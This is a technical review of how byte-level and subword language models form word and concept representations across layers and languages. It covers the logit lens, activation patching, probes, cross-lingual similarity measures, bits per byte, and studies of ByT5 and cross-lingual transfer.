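The logit lens is the easiest way to look for the layer at which a concept forms, because it requires no extra training. After the last layer, a subword model multiplies its internal state *h* by a matrix *U* that has one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives each entry *t* a score *z*ₜ, which the model converts to a probability proportional to e^*z*ₜ. The lens applies the same two steps to the state after an earlier layer.

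Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on the three sizes of Llama 2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* ("flower") and leaves its translation blank. At each layer, they measured the probability of the correct answer, 花, and of its English equivalent, "flower". This only works if both words are single vocabulary entries, so they searched the vocabulary for such pairs and found 139. For German, French and Russian, they also dropped every word that began with the same token as its English version, because the lens could not have distinguished the two languages for those words.

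In the 80-layer model, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The lens spread its probability almost evenly over the 32,000 entries, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. The entropy then fell to one or two bits as the English word appeared, and the Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers. Wendler and colleagues infer from this that the model's concepts lie closer to English than to other languages.

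The lens shows nothing in the first phase of layers, which matters most for the delay hypothesis. Wendler and colleagues think this is where the model joins the tokens of a word and builds larger units of meaning. The lens detects only the part of a state that points towards some vocabulary entry. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that lens readings can be poorly calibrated in early layers because training never prepares those states for the output layer. The study used the lens only on the last ten layers.

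The lens also reads the state at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer. It therefore shows the layer at which the answer appears, which may be many layers after the model forms the concept for *fleur*.

### What the lens sees in a byte model

In a byte model, the output layer has one row for each byte value, so the lens gives probabilities for the next byte, not the next word. 花 is E8 8A B1 in UTF-8, and 4,096 Chinese characters share its first byte. "Flower" starts with the byte for "f", as do "fire" and *fleur*. The Telugu word for "flower" starts with E0, as does every word in Telugu, Hindi, Tamil or Thai script. A high probability for E0 therefore indicates a group of scripts, but doesn't identify the language or the word.

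Choosing words carefully, as Wendler and colleagues did, does not avoid the problem either. To tell words apart by their first byte, each word would need to start with a different byte, and Chinese characters with three-byte codes have only six possible first bytes.

Scoring the whole word instead, by feeding the model the correct bytes one at a time and multiplying the lens's probabilities for each next byte, would reward predictable spelling. For example, after "flowe", the model can predict "r" from spelling alone. The first two bytes of a Telugu character are also easy to predict, so a long Telugu word would score well on many bytes that have nothing to do with its meaning. Low entropy is an unreliable sign that a concept has formed too, because valid UTF-8 allows only 64 values for the byte after E0 B0.

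Models that group bytes into patches add another problem, because their global layers have no output layer of their own. Reading a global state as a byte would require running it through the local decoder, which has nine layers in one version of the Byte Latent Transformer. The decoder might compute part of the concept itself, which would make the concept seem to form earlier than it does. ByT5's encoder has no output layer either, and its states reach the output only through the decoder.

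### Copying a concept from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a state, which the lens cannot do. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) paired translation prompts that differed in both the word and the languages. In one example, the source prompt asks Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the source prompt into the same place in the target prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded the model's answer.

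The model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon" when the state was copied at any of layers 0 to 11. From layer 12, it gave the Italian word for "lemon", so the copied state specified the output language but not yet the concept. From about layer 16 of 32, it gave the Italian word for "book". Each result is an average over 200 pairs of prompts.

The concept reaches the end of the prompt at layer 16, but the word's own position could hold it much earlier. In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues therefore copied the state at the last token of the word to be translated. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" if the copying started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. But they overwrote that position at the starting layer and every later one, so the result shows the layer by which the rest of the network has finished reading the word, and does not show where the concept forms either.

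A byte model would need a narrower version of this experiment, in which the researcher copies the state of the word's last byte at only one layer. If the model is still assembling the word at that layer, later layers will mix the copied state with the earlier letters of the replaced word, and the translation should fail. The earliest layer at which a single copy is enough would be a good estimate of where the concept forms. The copy has to happen before the model carries information about the word to the end of the prompt, so the test might miss a concept that forms very late.

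Scoring the answer is easier than with the lens, because the model can write out the whole translation, however many bytes it takes. Dumas and colleagues also used a prompt that asks for a definition. They copied in a concept, let the model describe it in a sentence, and measured how similar the sentence was to dictionary definitions. This would work equally well in bytes.

Patching can also show whether languages share a concept. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over prompts with five different input languages and patched in the average. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have interfered with the translation, but it made the correct translation more probable. They found the same improvement in five other subword models. The concepts were simple, mostly things one can draw. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses the same kind of patching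 to study how shared concepts emerge during training. In a byte model, averaging the last-byte states of an English word and its Telugu translation would test whether the two states are interchangeable, even when the words differ in length.

In patch models, a word's last patch can also contain the start of the next word, so a researcher would have to keep only prompts in which a patch ends where the word ends.

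### Probes at the last byte

A probe needs no output layer, and researchers have already used probes on ByT5. It is best to test probes at both a word's last byte and the byte after it, with the same rule for every language. The last byte is the first position at which a left-to-right model has seen the whole word, but the text so far may not show that the word has ended. After the "r" of "water", the text could still continue as "watermelon". A space after "water" rules this out, but Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words.

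A probe can also succeed without finding a concept. Every word has its own string of bytes, so a probe trained and tested on the same Telugu words could recognize them by spelling in a very early layer. Training it on English words and testing it on their Telugu translations would rule this out, because the two scripts have no letters in common.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) repeats a standard criticism that a probe's accuracy reflects both what the state holds and what the probe can learn, so it depends on the probe's size, its settings and the amount of data. This could distort comparisons between languages. If a researcher has 5,000 labelled words in English and 300 in Odia, the Odia probe may need a clearer signal, making the concept seem to form at a later layer. Giving every language the same number of words would remove that difference.

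### Similarity on parallel text, and four measures that disagree

Comparing whole sentences is the easiest method to apply to a byte model, because a researcher can average the states over all the bytes of a sentence. MEXA, the measure that von Rad and colleagues used, depends only on whether a sentence is more similar to its translation than to any other sentence, so it does not matter if all the similarities are high.

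In many models, all hidden states point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so the states for two unrelated words can look alike. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs of states.

Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of how much a model's languages share. They ran them on 21 subword models from five families, with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters, using the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages:

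- CKA (centered kernel alignment) checks whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in the other.
- ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) checks whether each neuron rises and falls on the same sentences in both languages.
- GMM dominance (from "Gaussian mixture model") keeps the directions that hold 98% of the variation, models each language as a cloud of points, and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
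- ILO (interlingual local overlap) finds the five nearest neighbours of each token's state and measures how often they come from other languages and how many other languages they cover.

They then fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks, tested it in up to nine other languages, and checked how well each measure predicted performance in those languages. They also looked at each task separately and checked whether the link held between models of the same family. Comparing models within a family matters because families differ in training data and design, which could raise both sharing and transfer.

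| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Tasks with a significant link (of 5) | Link within families (*p*-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 5 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 2 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0 | 0.93 |

Only ILO passed every check, including one for model size. In the models that GMM dominance scores highest, two directions out of a thousand or more hold 98% of the variation, so the score depends only on the plane they span. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a state, and these did no better than chance in that plane but were right 96% to 99% of the time in the remaining directions. GMM dominance therefore overrates these models, because it leaves out the directions that separate the languages. It underrates XGLM, a multilingual model whose variation is spread over many directions. XGLM-4.5B gets a score of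 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B, although XGLM scores much higher on ILO (0.44 against 0.15) and on transfer (0.55 against 0.41).

ILO is the best of the four for comparing models, but that does not show that it measures depth. Holmström and colleagues validated a model's highest ILO score over all its layers, which measures how much the languages mix. It is still unclear whether the first layer to pass some threshold means anything. The 21 models also come from only five families, none of them takes bytes as input, and the ten languages all have plenty of data.

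In a byte model, ILO might also be high because words share letters rather than meaning. Ziegler and colleagues found the same problem when their byte models matched translations. Comparing only last-byte states could reduce it. Even in subword models, all four measures were somewhat higher when a model's languages shared more vocabulary entries, with correlations of about 0.33 to 0.41.

The stage of training also matters. In BLOOM-1.1B, a multilingual model, ILO and GMM dominance both jumped between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, while in the 560-million-parameter version neither jumped. If a byte model has gone through such a jump and a subword model has not, or the reverse, the difference between them may have little to do with whether they use bytes or subwords.

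### Counting depth with local and global layers

Relative depth is ambiguous for a model with more than one stack of layers. Layer 12 of ByT5-Large and layer 8 of mT5-Large are at the same relative depth within their encoders. But if depth is measured across all 48 layers of each model, they are at 0.25 and 0.17, so a concept that formed at these layers would appear to form later in the byte model.

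In patch models, the choice of which layers to count also changes the gap between languages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has one local encoder layer, 24 global layers and nine local decoder layers, and that a concept forms at global layer 6 in English and 12 in Telugu. Counting only the global layers gives depths of 0.25 and 0.50, a gap of 0.25. Counting all 34 layers gives 0.21 and 0.38, a gap of 0.18, which is nearly a third smaller.

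Counting only global layers fails when a concept in one language forms before the first of them. The Byte Latent Transformer's hash tables can supply a vector for the whole of "water" before any layer runs, so the English concept might already exist when the first global layer starts, and its depth would be zero. Counting all layers equally is also wrong, because a local layer is smaller than a global one but runs on every byte. The most useful report would name the stage and the layer ("global layer 6 of 24") and give the relative depth under both counts. A conclusion that holds under only one count is an artifact of the counting method.

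### Why bits per byte cannot stand in for depth

Many papers on byte models report bits per byte and treat it as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it is not. If a tokenizer cuts a text of *B* bytes into *N* tokens and the model's total loss on it is *L*, then

BPB = *L*/*B* = (*N*/*B*) × (*L*/*N*),

which is tokens per byte times loss per token. An untrained model gives every entry in a vocabulary of size *V* about the same probability, so its loss per token is log₂ *V*. A larger vocabulary raises this number and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two changes do not cancel.

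For example, an untrained model whose tokenizer has 32,000 entries and averages four bytes per token scores about 15/4, or 3.7 bits per byte. An untrained byte model scores 8, as does an untrained model that treats every block of *k* bytes as one unit, because it has 256^*k* possible units and *N*/*B* is 1/*k*. The subword model scores lower because its tokenizer has already learned which strings are common.

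This head start depends on the language. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained tokenizers with many vocabulary sizes on several kinds of text. An untrained model scored best with about 24,000 entries for English, 117,000 for Russian and 504 for Hindi. The Hindi figure is probably so small because a few hundred merges are enough to absorb the predictable first bytes of each Devanagari character. For Chinese, the score was still improving at about a million entries.

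Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no score can have three desirable properties at once: only the true distribution of text scores best, models that make the same predictions get the same score, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two. It remains a fair measure of how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text, but it is a weaker guide to ability. Across 85 versions of one network with different tokenizers, its correlation with scores on four tests of grammar, mathematics and coding was between −0.30 and +0.02, where a strong link would be close to −1.

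Bits per byte is even worse for comparing languages. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 subword tokenizers and scored them in 31 languages. In the main comparison, the models had 1.27 billion parameters and differed only in their tokenizers. Language explained 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte, so the tokenizer could account for almost none of it. A table of bits per byte by language therefore mostly shows how each language is written and how much training text it had. Meister and colleagues recommend also reporting bits per sentence on parallel text, which has the same content in every language.

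Within a language, the tokenizer still matters. In all 31 languages, its effect was larger than the variation between repeated training runs, and the effect was larger for languages with less training text. The best tokenizer also differed between languages, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language.

Meister and colleagues then gave languages with little data a larger share of the text used to build the vocabulary, and the model got worse at predicting these languages. When Tamil received the largest share, its bits per byte rose by 0.267, or by 0.14 when no training text was repeated. They suspect that the model saw too little Tamil to learn good representations for the extra entries. Von Rad and colleagues found that a fairer vocabulary improved alignment, but they studied five languages with plenty of text, and each language made up half of its model's training tokens.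 For a language like Odia, the vocabulary and the shortage of text may be hard to treat separately. A byte model has no rare vocabulary entries to learn, so it could avoid this problem even if its concepts form no earlier.

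## How byte models build words across their layers

Few researchers have looked inside byte models, and none seems to have measured the layer at which representations of whole words form in any language. The closest evidence comes from ByT5, which two groups have compared with its subword counterpart mT5, and from an October 2026 model with 28 layers that processes every byte without grouping bytes into patches. Some states in these models hold information about whole words. It is harder to tell at which layer those states form, and whether that layer is the same for Hindi and English.

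### Grammar in the layers of ByT5

Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, tested what information about word forms ByT5-Base and mT5-Base encode. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, for 43 tasks in 17 languages. Each task was to predict one grammatical property of a word in a sentence (its number, gender, case or tense). For each task, they ran 2,000 examples through the model, recorded the word's state after every layer, and trained a probe on those states. They then tested the probe on 200 new examples.

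ByT5 and mT5 both split words into pieces, so Dang and colleagues had to choose which state to use for each word. In ByT5, the state at the last byte gave an average accuracy of 82.86%, while the average over all the word's bytes gave 76.40%. In mT5, the last subword gave 82.57% and the average over subwords gave 75.28%. This suggests that the state at a word's last byte collects information from the letters before it. However, many languages mark grammar at the end of a word, so the last letter alone is a good hint about it.

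Those scores come from the final layer, where the two models are almost level. In the vectors that enter the first layer, however, probes recover more grammatical information from mT5 than from ByT5. Probe accuracy on ByT5 rises sharply after the first layer and later matches that on mT5. Dang and colleagues conclude that ByT5 needs more layers to reach the same result.

Part of this delay comes from the units each model reads. mT5's input vector at the end of a word can stand for an ending such as "ing", or for the whole word. ByT5's stands for one byte, so "singing" and "bag" have the same vector at their last letter, and the first layer is the earliest place where the two can differ. It would be more useful to know how many layers ByT5 takes to catch up in each language, but Dang and colleagues plotted accuracy by layer without setting a threshold. They describe ByT5 as on par with mT5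 in the early layers, but also as learning morphology later. Both can be true if ByT5 closes most of the gap in its first layer or two. ByT5's encoder also has more layers, which makes comparing the models by depth even less exact.

Both models encode the grammar of English, Dutch, Portuguese, Spanish, Basque and Hebrew from the early layers, and accuracy in these languages improves little with depth. In most of the other languages, accuracy peaks in the middle layers and then dips slightly. Hebrew is in the first group even though its letters take two bytes each, so a longer encoding does not by itself delay grammar to later layers.

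### Hindi, Turkish and Arabic

At first sight, removing the vocabulary helps Hindi a great deal and harms Turkish and Arabic. Averaged over tasks, the probes scored 67.83% on mT5 and 87.50% on ByT5 in Hindi, 94.78% and 83.69% in Turkish, and 66.17% and 49.25% in Arabic. The Hindi gain is what one would hope to see if the tokenizer had been breaking up Hindi words. But it comes from one task out of three, and that task is one of six in which a probe did worse than random guessing:

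| Task | Possible answers | mT5 (% correct) | ByT5 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi case | 2 | 13.00 | 81.58 |
| Russian gender | 3 | 8.46 | 82.98 |
| Russian tense | 3 | 92.54 | 9.59 |
| German gender | 3 | 29.85 | 74.42 |
| French tense | 4 | 21.29 | 46.30 |
| Latvian gender | 3 | 68.00 | 32.61 |

A probe that is wrong 87% of the time on a two-way question has either swapped the labels or predicted the rarer one almost every time. Either way, the score doesn't show that mT5 lacks the information. Dang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so a second run would probably change several of these numbers. mT5 is ahead by four to five points on the other two Hindi tasks, gender and number.

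Without the six tasks, mT5 averages 89.7% and ByT5 averages 86.7%. Even the near-tie in the published averages is uncertain, because the paper's tables do not quite agree. The mean of ByT5's 43 task scores is 82.3%, just below mT5's, and its two Turkish tasks average 81.10%, but the summary by language lists 83.69%.

The Turkish loss is more believable because neither model's probe failed there. Most of the loss comes from case, which has seven possible answers and on which the probe scored 95.57% for mT5 and 72.88% for ByT5. Turkish letters take only one or two bytes, so encoding length is an unlikely cause. The Arabic figure comes from a single task, also case. Arabic writers usually omit the short vowels that mark case, so a probe has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

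These results do not show that byte input narrows the gaps between languages. If it did, ByT5 should gain most over mT5 in the languages that subword tokenizers handle worst, but mT5 leads on four of the six tasks in Hindi, Urdu and Arabic. ByT5's two wins are the failed Hindi probe and a lead of less than one point. With 200 test examples, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so many of the smaller differences could be noise. mT5's vocabulary of about 250,000 entries may also split Hindi into fewer pieces than Qwen3's does, which would leave less for ByT5 to improve.

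The raw scores also cannot be used to rank the languages, because Hindi nouns have two cases in this dataset and Estonian nouns have 18. Dang and colleagues also fitted a regression and found that accuracy rose with a language's share of the training text, and rose more steeply in languages with irregular word forms. The amount of text is one of the rival explanations that using a byte model does not rule out, but the regression included the failed probes.

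Models that read pictures of text have a similar slow start. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) compares such models with XLM-R, a multilingual subword encoder, using linear probes trained on every layer. XLM-R reaches high accuracy in its early layers, while the pixel models start low and improve with depth. In the deeper layers, the pixel models perform about as well as XLM-R in Spanish and Turkish but stay behind in Arabic, possibly because of how the researchers drew Arabic words. A late start therefore seems common to models that begin from pieces smaller than subwords, and whether they catch up depends on the language.

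All these probes test grammar, which a model can often infer from a word's ending. They do not test whether the model represents the meanings of पानी and "water" in the same way.

### Protecting the early layers of ByT5

A translation experiment gives a rougher view of what ByT5's layers do. In *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, Edman, Sarti and colleagues fine-tuned ByT5-Large and mT5-Large to translate German into English. After long training on German, ByT5 got much worse at translating from other languages. To find the layers responsible, they froze one part of the network after the first 2,000 steps and kept training the rest. The table gives chrF++ scores for German and for the average of the other languages in FLORES-200. chrF++ measures overlap with a human translation in letters and words, on a scale of 0 to 100.

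| Part left unchanged | ByT5, German | ByT5, other languages | mT5, German | mT5, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3 | 23.4 | 58.1 | 34.4 |
| Input vectors | 59.1 | 26.1 | 58.7 | 36.3 |
| First eighth of the encoder | 59.0 | 30.7 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| First quarter | 58.7 | 37.2 | 57.9 | 35.5 |
| First half | 57.2 | 38.1 | 32.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole encoder | 57.3 | 37.6 | 31.1 | 19.3 |

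Protecting the first nine of the 36 layers in ByT5's encoder prevents nearly all the damage, and protecting more layers helps little. Edman and colleagues infer that most of ByT5's language-specific processing happens in those nine layers. mT5 loses little even with no layers protected, and they suggest that its large table of input vectors already handles this processing.

This fits the idea that a byte model uses its early layers to turn each language's spelling into something more general. But the experiment shows which layers training on German damaged, which is only indirect evidence of what those layers normally do. They could be assembling words, learning which letters tend to follow each other, or both. The scores are also averages over about 200 languages, so they cannot show whether the early stage takes longer for a script with three-byte letters.

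### Word starts in ByT5's translations

Edman and colleagues also asked whether ByT5 translates letter by letter or word by word. ByT5 writes its translation one byte at a time, and each prediction can depend on both the source sentence and the translation so far. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much the probability of the next byte would change if each input byte's vector changed slightly. They then expressed the influence of the source and of the translation so far as shares that add up to 1.

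If ByT5 translated letter by letter, the source's share of the influence on each letter should stay roughly even through a word. If it translated word by word, the share should be high at the first letter, where the model has to choose the word, and then fall. The share also falls over the course of a sentence, because the longer translation gives the model more context, so Edman and colleagues divided each value by the average for its position in the sentence. The share still fell within words in every language pair. After the first letters, most of the influence came from the earlier letters of the same word.

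With more training, the model's reliance on the source dropped more steeply after the start of a word. A model fine-tuned on 250,000 German sentences relied on the source more at the start of a word and less after it than one fine-tuned on 400. When the model trained on 250,000 sentences translated from Dutch and from Limburgish, a language spoken around the Dutch-German border, the drop was as gentle as in the model trained on 400. Edman and colleagues suspect that large amounts of training let a model memorize pairs of German and English words, which do not carry over to related languages.

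In translation into Russian, the source's share rises and falls every two bytes and peaks at the first byte of each letter. It settles after about six bytes, compared with about three in languages with Latin letters. Since a Russian letter takes two bytes, the share settles at about the third letter in both cases. This is some evidence that ByT5 treats a two-byte letter as a unit and that the extra bytes add little work. But this evidence is only about how the model writes Russian, and the delay hypothesis is about how a model reads a language.

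A drop in reliance on the source within words does not prove that ByT5 has a representation of the word. The start of a word is the hardest part to predict, so a model that had only learned to spell would also need the source there and could then finish the word from its first letters. Similarly, Hwang and colleagues report that the first stage of their two-stage H-Net places boundaries at spaces and also after the first few letters of a word, because the remaining letters are then easy to predict.

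Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, measured how unevenly prediction difficulty is spread across bytes. Their billion-parameter byte model predicted 57% of the bytes in a mixed text sample with a loss below 0.1 bits each, and 7% with a loss above 4 bits. In a subword model of similar size, with each token's loss divided evenly among its bytes, the shares were 16% and 2%. Most of this difference disappeared when they averaged the byte model's losses over the same tokens. The Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net gave almost the same shares as the byte model, despite their very different designs. The unevenness therefore seems to come mostly from the text, and it is little evidence of where any of these models assembles a word.

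Gradients also run through the whole network, so the method cannot show which layer produces the pattern. Even if ByT5 builds a state for a whole word, it keeps the word's letters available, as a copying test by Edman and colleagues shows. They replaced the names in a German test set with random letters. After training on 400 examples, ByT5 copied 91% of these strings correctly into its translations, while mT5 copied 25%. With 250,000 examples, the figures were 92% and 71%.

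### Copying a phrase without spaces

Wang and colleagues looked for word-level structure inside their byte model, which processes every byte through all 28 of its layers. At this size, the model averaged 54.3% accuracy over 21 English tasks, compared with 52.8% for a subword model of the same depth, but it needed several times as much computation.

They gave the model an instruction to copy a short phrase, then the phrase, then the phrase again. Each of the ten phrases had six five-letter English words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily". For each letter of the copy, they recorded which letters of the original the model attended to as it predicted that letter. They averaged the results over the phrases and all the attention heads, the separate attention units within a layer.

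When the model copied a phrase, attention in its middle layers gathered near the ends of words and returned to the same position for several letters in a row. Copying letter by letter would instead have produced a diagonal line in the attention map, as the model attended to each letter of the original in turn. The pattern remained when Wang and colleagues removed the spaces, so that the phrase began "quietbirdscross". It also remained in layer 24 when they separated the words with a vertical bar, a semicolon or the word "and". The state near a word's end therefore appears to hold enough information for the model to copy several letters.

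The layers may not have assembled that information, however. Like the Byte Latent Transformer, this model adds learned vectors for strings of bytes to its input, here strings of five to eight bytes. Every word in the test has five letters, so at the "s" of "birds" the model receives a vector for the whole string "birds" before its first layer runs, and that string will have appeared many times in its training data. One letter earlier, in the phrase without spaces, the five-byte string is "tbird", which is rare. The ends of words would therefore stand out even if no layer had joined any letters. Words of nine letters or more would be a better test, because they are longer than the strings these vectors cover.

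The attention maps also cover only seven of the network's layers. The remaining three quarters of the layers use Gated DeltaNet, which carries a running memory along the text instead of looking back at particular positions. These layers could be passing information about letters to the end of a word, and the maps would not show it. The words also all have the same length, so they end at the same positions in every phrase, and the experiment cannot distinguish attention to words from attention to every fifth letter.

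Evidence from Chinese weakly supports the word-based reading. *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?* (2020) examined a model that reads Chinese one character at a time, without spaces between words. In one attention head in its third layer, the last character of a word mostly attends to the word's first character. In another head in the same layer, 利, the first character of 利用 ("use"), attends most to 外, the first character of the next word. Chinese characters carry meaning on their own, so these results are little evidence about scripts in which a model has to build meaning from single letters or bytes.

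Hwang and colleagues made a similar check on H-Net by removing the spaces from an English example, and H-Net's learned boundaries still followed the content. Because H-Net has no table of strings at its input, this is slightly better evidence that a byte model can find words without spaces. But it comes from a single passage, and a boundary in the right place does not show that the model has formed the word's meaning.

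### Running late layers on averaged bytes

A position that attracts attention may still matter little to the model's answers. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether their byte model, without retraining, could still work with word-like units in some of its layers. They used a smaller byte model of 200 million parameters to divide each prompt into spans averaging about four bytes, a method close to entropy patching. They then averaged the states of the bytes in each span and ran a chosen range of layers on those averages. Finally, they added the change these layers had made to each span back to the states of its individual bytes and ran the remaining layers as usual.

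The byte model's scores fell when averaging started before about layer 17, but recovered when it started from that layer on. With layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the network, running on averages, scores on tests of spelling, knowledge and image questions stayed close to the original model's. Averaging damaged the subword model in almost every range of layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tolerance is a property of the byte model, not a general consequence of averaging.

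That comparison favours the byte model in two ways. First, four bytes are less than an average English word, but four of the subword model's tokens hold about 18 bytes, or roughly three words. Averaging three words destroys much more information than averaging the letters of one, so a fair test would have used spans of similar length in bytes. Second, during the first 30% of its training steps, the byte model's input consisted of averages of four neighbouring byte vectors, a technique for getting through more text. By default, the subword model was not trained this way.

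Each byte in the test also keeps its own state and only receives an addition from the averaged layers, so the last layer still has every letter to work with. The text the model generates is never averaged. Late layers might contribute little on these tests, in which case almost any treatment of them would do no harm. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by skipping layers 21 to 27 altogether, but they report no such run. Their result shows that late layers can do without separate updates for every byte, but not that the earlier layers have assembled words.

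The harm that averaging does in earlier layers could be more informative about how deep word assembly goes. If averaging fails until layer 17 because words are still incomplete, assembly would take more than half of the network's layers, many more than subword models need for English words split in two. But averaging mixes the finished state at a word's last byte with the unfinished states before it, and probes on ByT5 lost more than six points when Dang and colleagues averaged a word's bytes. Keeping only the last byte's state from each span might therefore work in much earlier layers, and that would be a better estimate of when words are complete.

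Training models with word-level layers in different places would avoid giving an already trained network unfamiliar input. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) describes 12- and 24-layer byte models whose word-level layers come in the middle, come after most of the character-level layers, or alternate with them. It aims to find which arrangement helps models handle letters, but the same design could show how many byte-level layers a model needs before word-level ones become useful.

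Stronger causal evidence comes from subword models given single characters instead of their usual tokens. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that these models rebuild whole-word states through early-layer attention among the characters of each word, and that they depend on these states to understand the text. However, these models had learned most common words as single tokens, so they already had whole-word states to rebuild. A byte model has never received a word as one token, so it might assemble words later or in a different form.

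The measurements that could settle this are missing for byte models. Von Rad and colleagues tracked alignment in every layer as their subword models trained, and the benefit of a fairer vocabulary appeared after two to five billion training tokens. No one seems to have published similar measurements for a byte model, or to have studied one with the logit lens, activation patching or sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split internal states into many features, only a few of them active at once.

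Wang and colleagues ran both their experiments on English. The phrases the model had to copy contain only unaccented letters, and the appendices list no test in any other language. The results might be quite different in Hindi. As in the Byte Latent Transformer, the strings in the input tables are too short to cover पानी, so the layers would have to join the parts of the word.

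## Evidence that byte models share knowledge across languages

The studies of ByT5's layers do not settle whether a byte model represents पानी and "water" in the same way. Researchers also test for shared knowledge through transfer, by teaching a model something in one language and checking whether it helps in another. If it does, some of what the model learned is not tied to one language's bytes. Byte models do transfer between languages, but these tests measure only the outcome and cannot show which layer is responsible.

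### Counting the text that pretraining saves

In *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, de Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024) measured how much less text a byte model needs in a new language when it has already learned another. They trained three small models (65 million parameters, ten layers), each on about 6 billion bytes of web text in English, Russian or Chinese. They trained copies of each model on between 6 million and 6 billion bytes of a second language, chosen from a list of ten. For comparison, they trained other models on the second language alone.

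Their measure, data transfer, is

D_T = D_E − D_F,

where D_F is the amount of text in the second language that the pretrained model received, and D_E is the amount that a model trained from scratch needs to predict the language equally well. After 6 MB of Arabic, the model that had started with English reached a perplexity of 2.82, which means that it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.82 equally likely bytes. A model trained from scratch on the same 6 MB reached only 6.44, and would need about 107 MB to reach 2.82. English pretraining therefore saved 101 MB of Arabic.

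| Pretraining language | Arabic, perplexity | Arabic, D_T (MB) | Finnish, perplexity | Finnish, D_T (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.44 | – | 12.71 | – |
| English | 2.82 | 101.0 | 3.57 | 76.6 |
| Russian | 2.83 | 99.0 | 3.80 | 51.0 |
| Chinese | 2.88 | 90.6 | 3.98 | 49.7 |

(The paper's running text gives other figures for Finnish, two of which belong to Indonesian in its own results table.)

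For Arabic, starting from English, Russian or Chinese saves almost the same amount of training data, although the three languages have little in common. De Souza and colleagues take such similar savings as evidence that the models learn something independent of any particular language. For Finnish, the savings differ more, with English saving about 1.5 times as much as Russian or Chinese.

Part of the unevenness probably comes from the measure. In Finnish, starting from Russian instead of Chinese lowers perplexity by 0.18 and adds 1.3 MB to D_T. Starting from English instead of Russian lowers perplexity by 0.23, only slightly more, but adds 25.6 MB. A model trained from scratch improves more slowly as its dataset grows, so the same gain requires far more text when the dataset is already large. De Souza and colleagues also drew straight lines between the dataset sizes they tested, which can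 make the change abrupt. Of their 27 language pairs, 12 have a D_T between 47 and 52 MB, and none falls between 52 and 66 MB. For most target languages, one starting language stands out while the other two give similar values. They attribute this similarity to shared knowledge, but a sharp bend in the curve could produce the same pattern.

The knowledge that transfers may also be more basic than concepts. De Souza and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 bytes, so 6 MB fills about 11 batches, and ten passes over it make about 115 updates. If the models trained from scratch followed the same schedule, they had barely begun to learn. The one trained on 6 MB of English had a perplexity of 16.3, or about 4 bits per byte, roughly what a model would score using only letter frequencies. After any pretraining that produces working attention layers, such as ones that copy repeated strings,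 a model would need much less text than one trained this briefly from scratch.

Specific knowledge of a related language helps too. Pretraining on Portuguese saved 164 MB of Spanish training data, compared with 121 MB for pretraining on English, 68 MB for Russian and 50 MB for Chinese. Across all pairs, D_T correlated only weakly with the distance between the languages (−0.09 to −0.15, depending on the kind of distance), but there were too few starting languages for these correlations to rule out an effect. D_T also correlated weakly with the amount of stray text from one language in the other's data (0.19 or 0.27, depending on which dataset contained it).

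De Souza and colleagues also ran a small test of understanding, fine-tuning the models on 6,500 Portuguese examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Random guessing would score 50%. The model pretrained on Portuguese scored 85.0%, the Russian one 82.0%, the English one 78.6% and the Chinese one 65.6%. Pretraining on English had helped far more than pretraining on Russian for predicting Spanish, but Russian helped more on this Portuguese task, so the ranking of starting languages depends on the test.

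### Ten models with one language each

Abonizio, de Souza and colleagues (2022) showed in *MonoByte* that a model can score high on this kind of task even if it has never learned a real language. They released ten byte models with the design of ByT5-Small (300 million parameters). Each was trained on a single language and processed about 65 billion bytes. They fine-tuned and tested each model only in its own language, so the experiment does not measure transfer, but the models can be compared with ByT5-Small, which learned 101 languages together.

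They also trained two models on artificial text, one on random strings of words and the other on common Spanish words in random order but with a nested structure, like opening and closing brackets. The table shows averages over seven languages for the inference task and six for question answering.

| Pretraining text | Inference (% correct) | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of words | 35.9 | 0.2 |
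| Nested random words | 65.5 | 23.7 |
| One real language | 73.4 | 61.1 |
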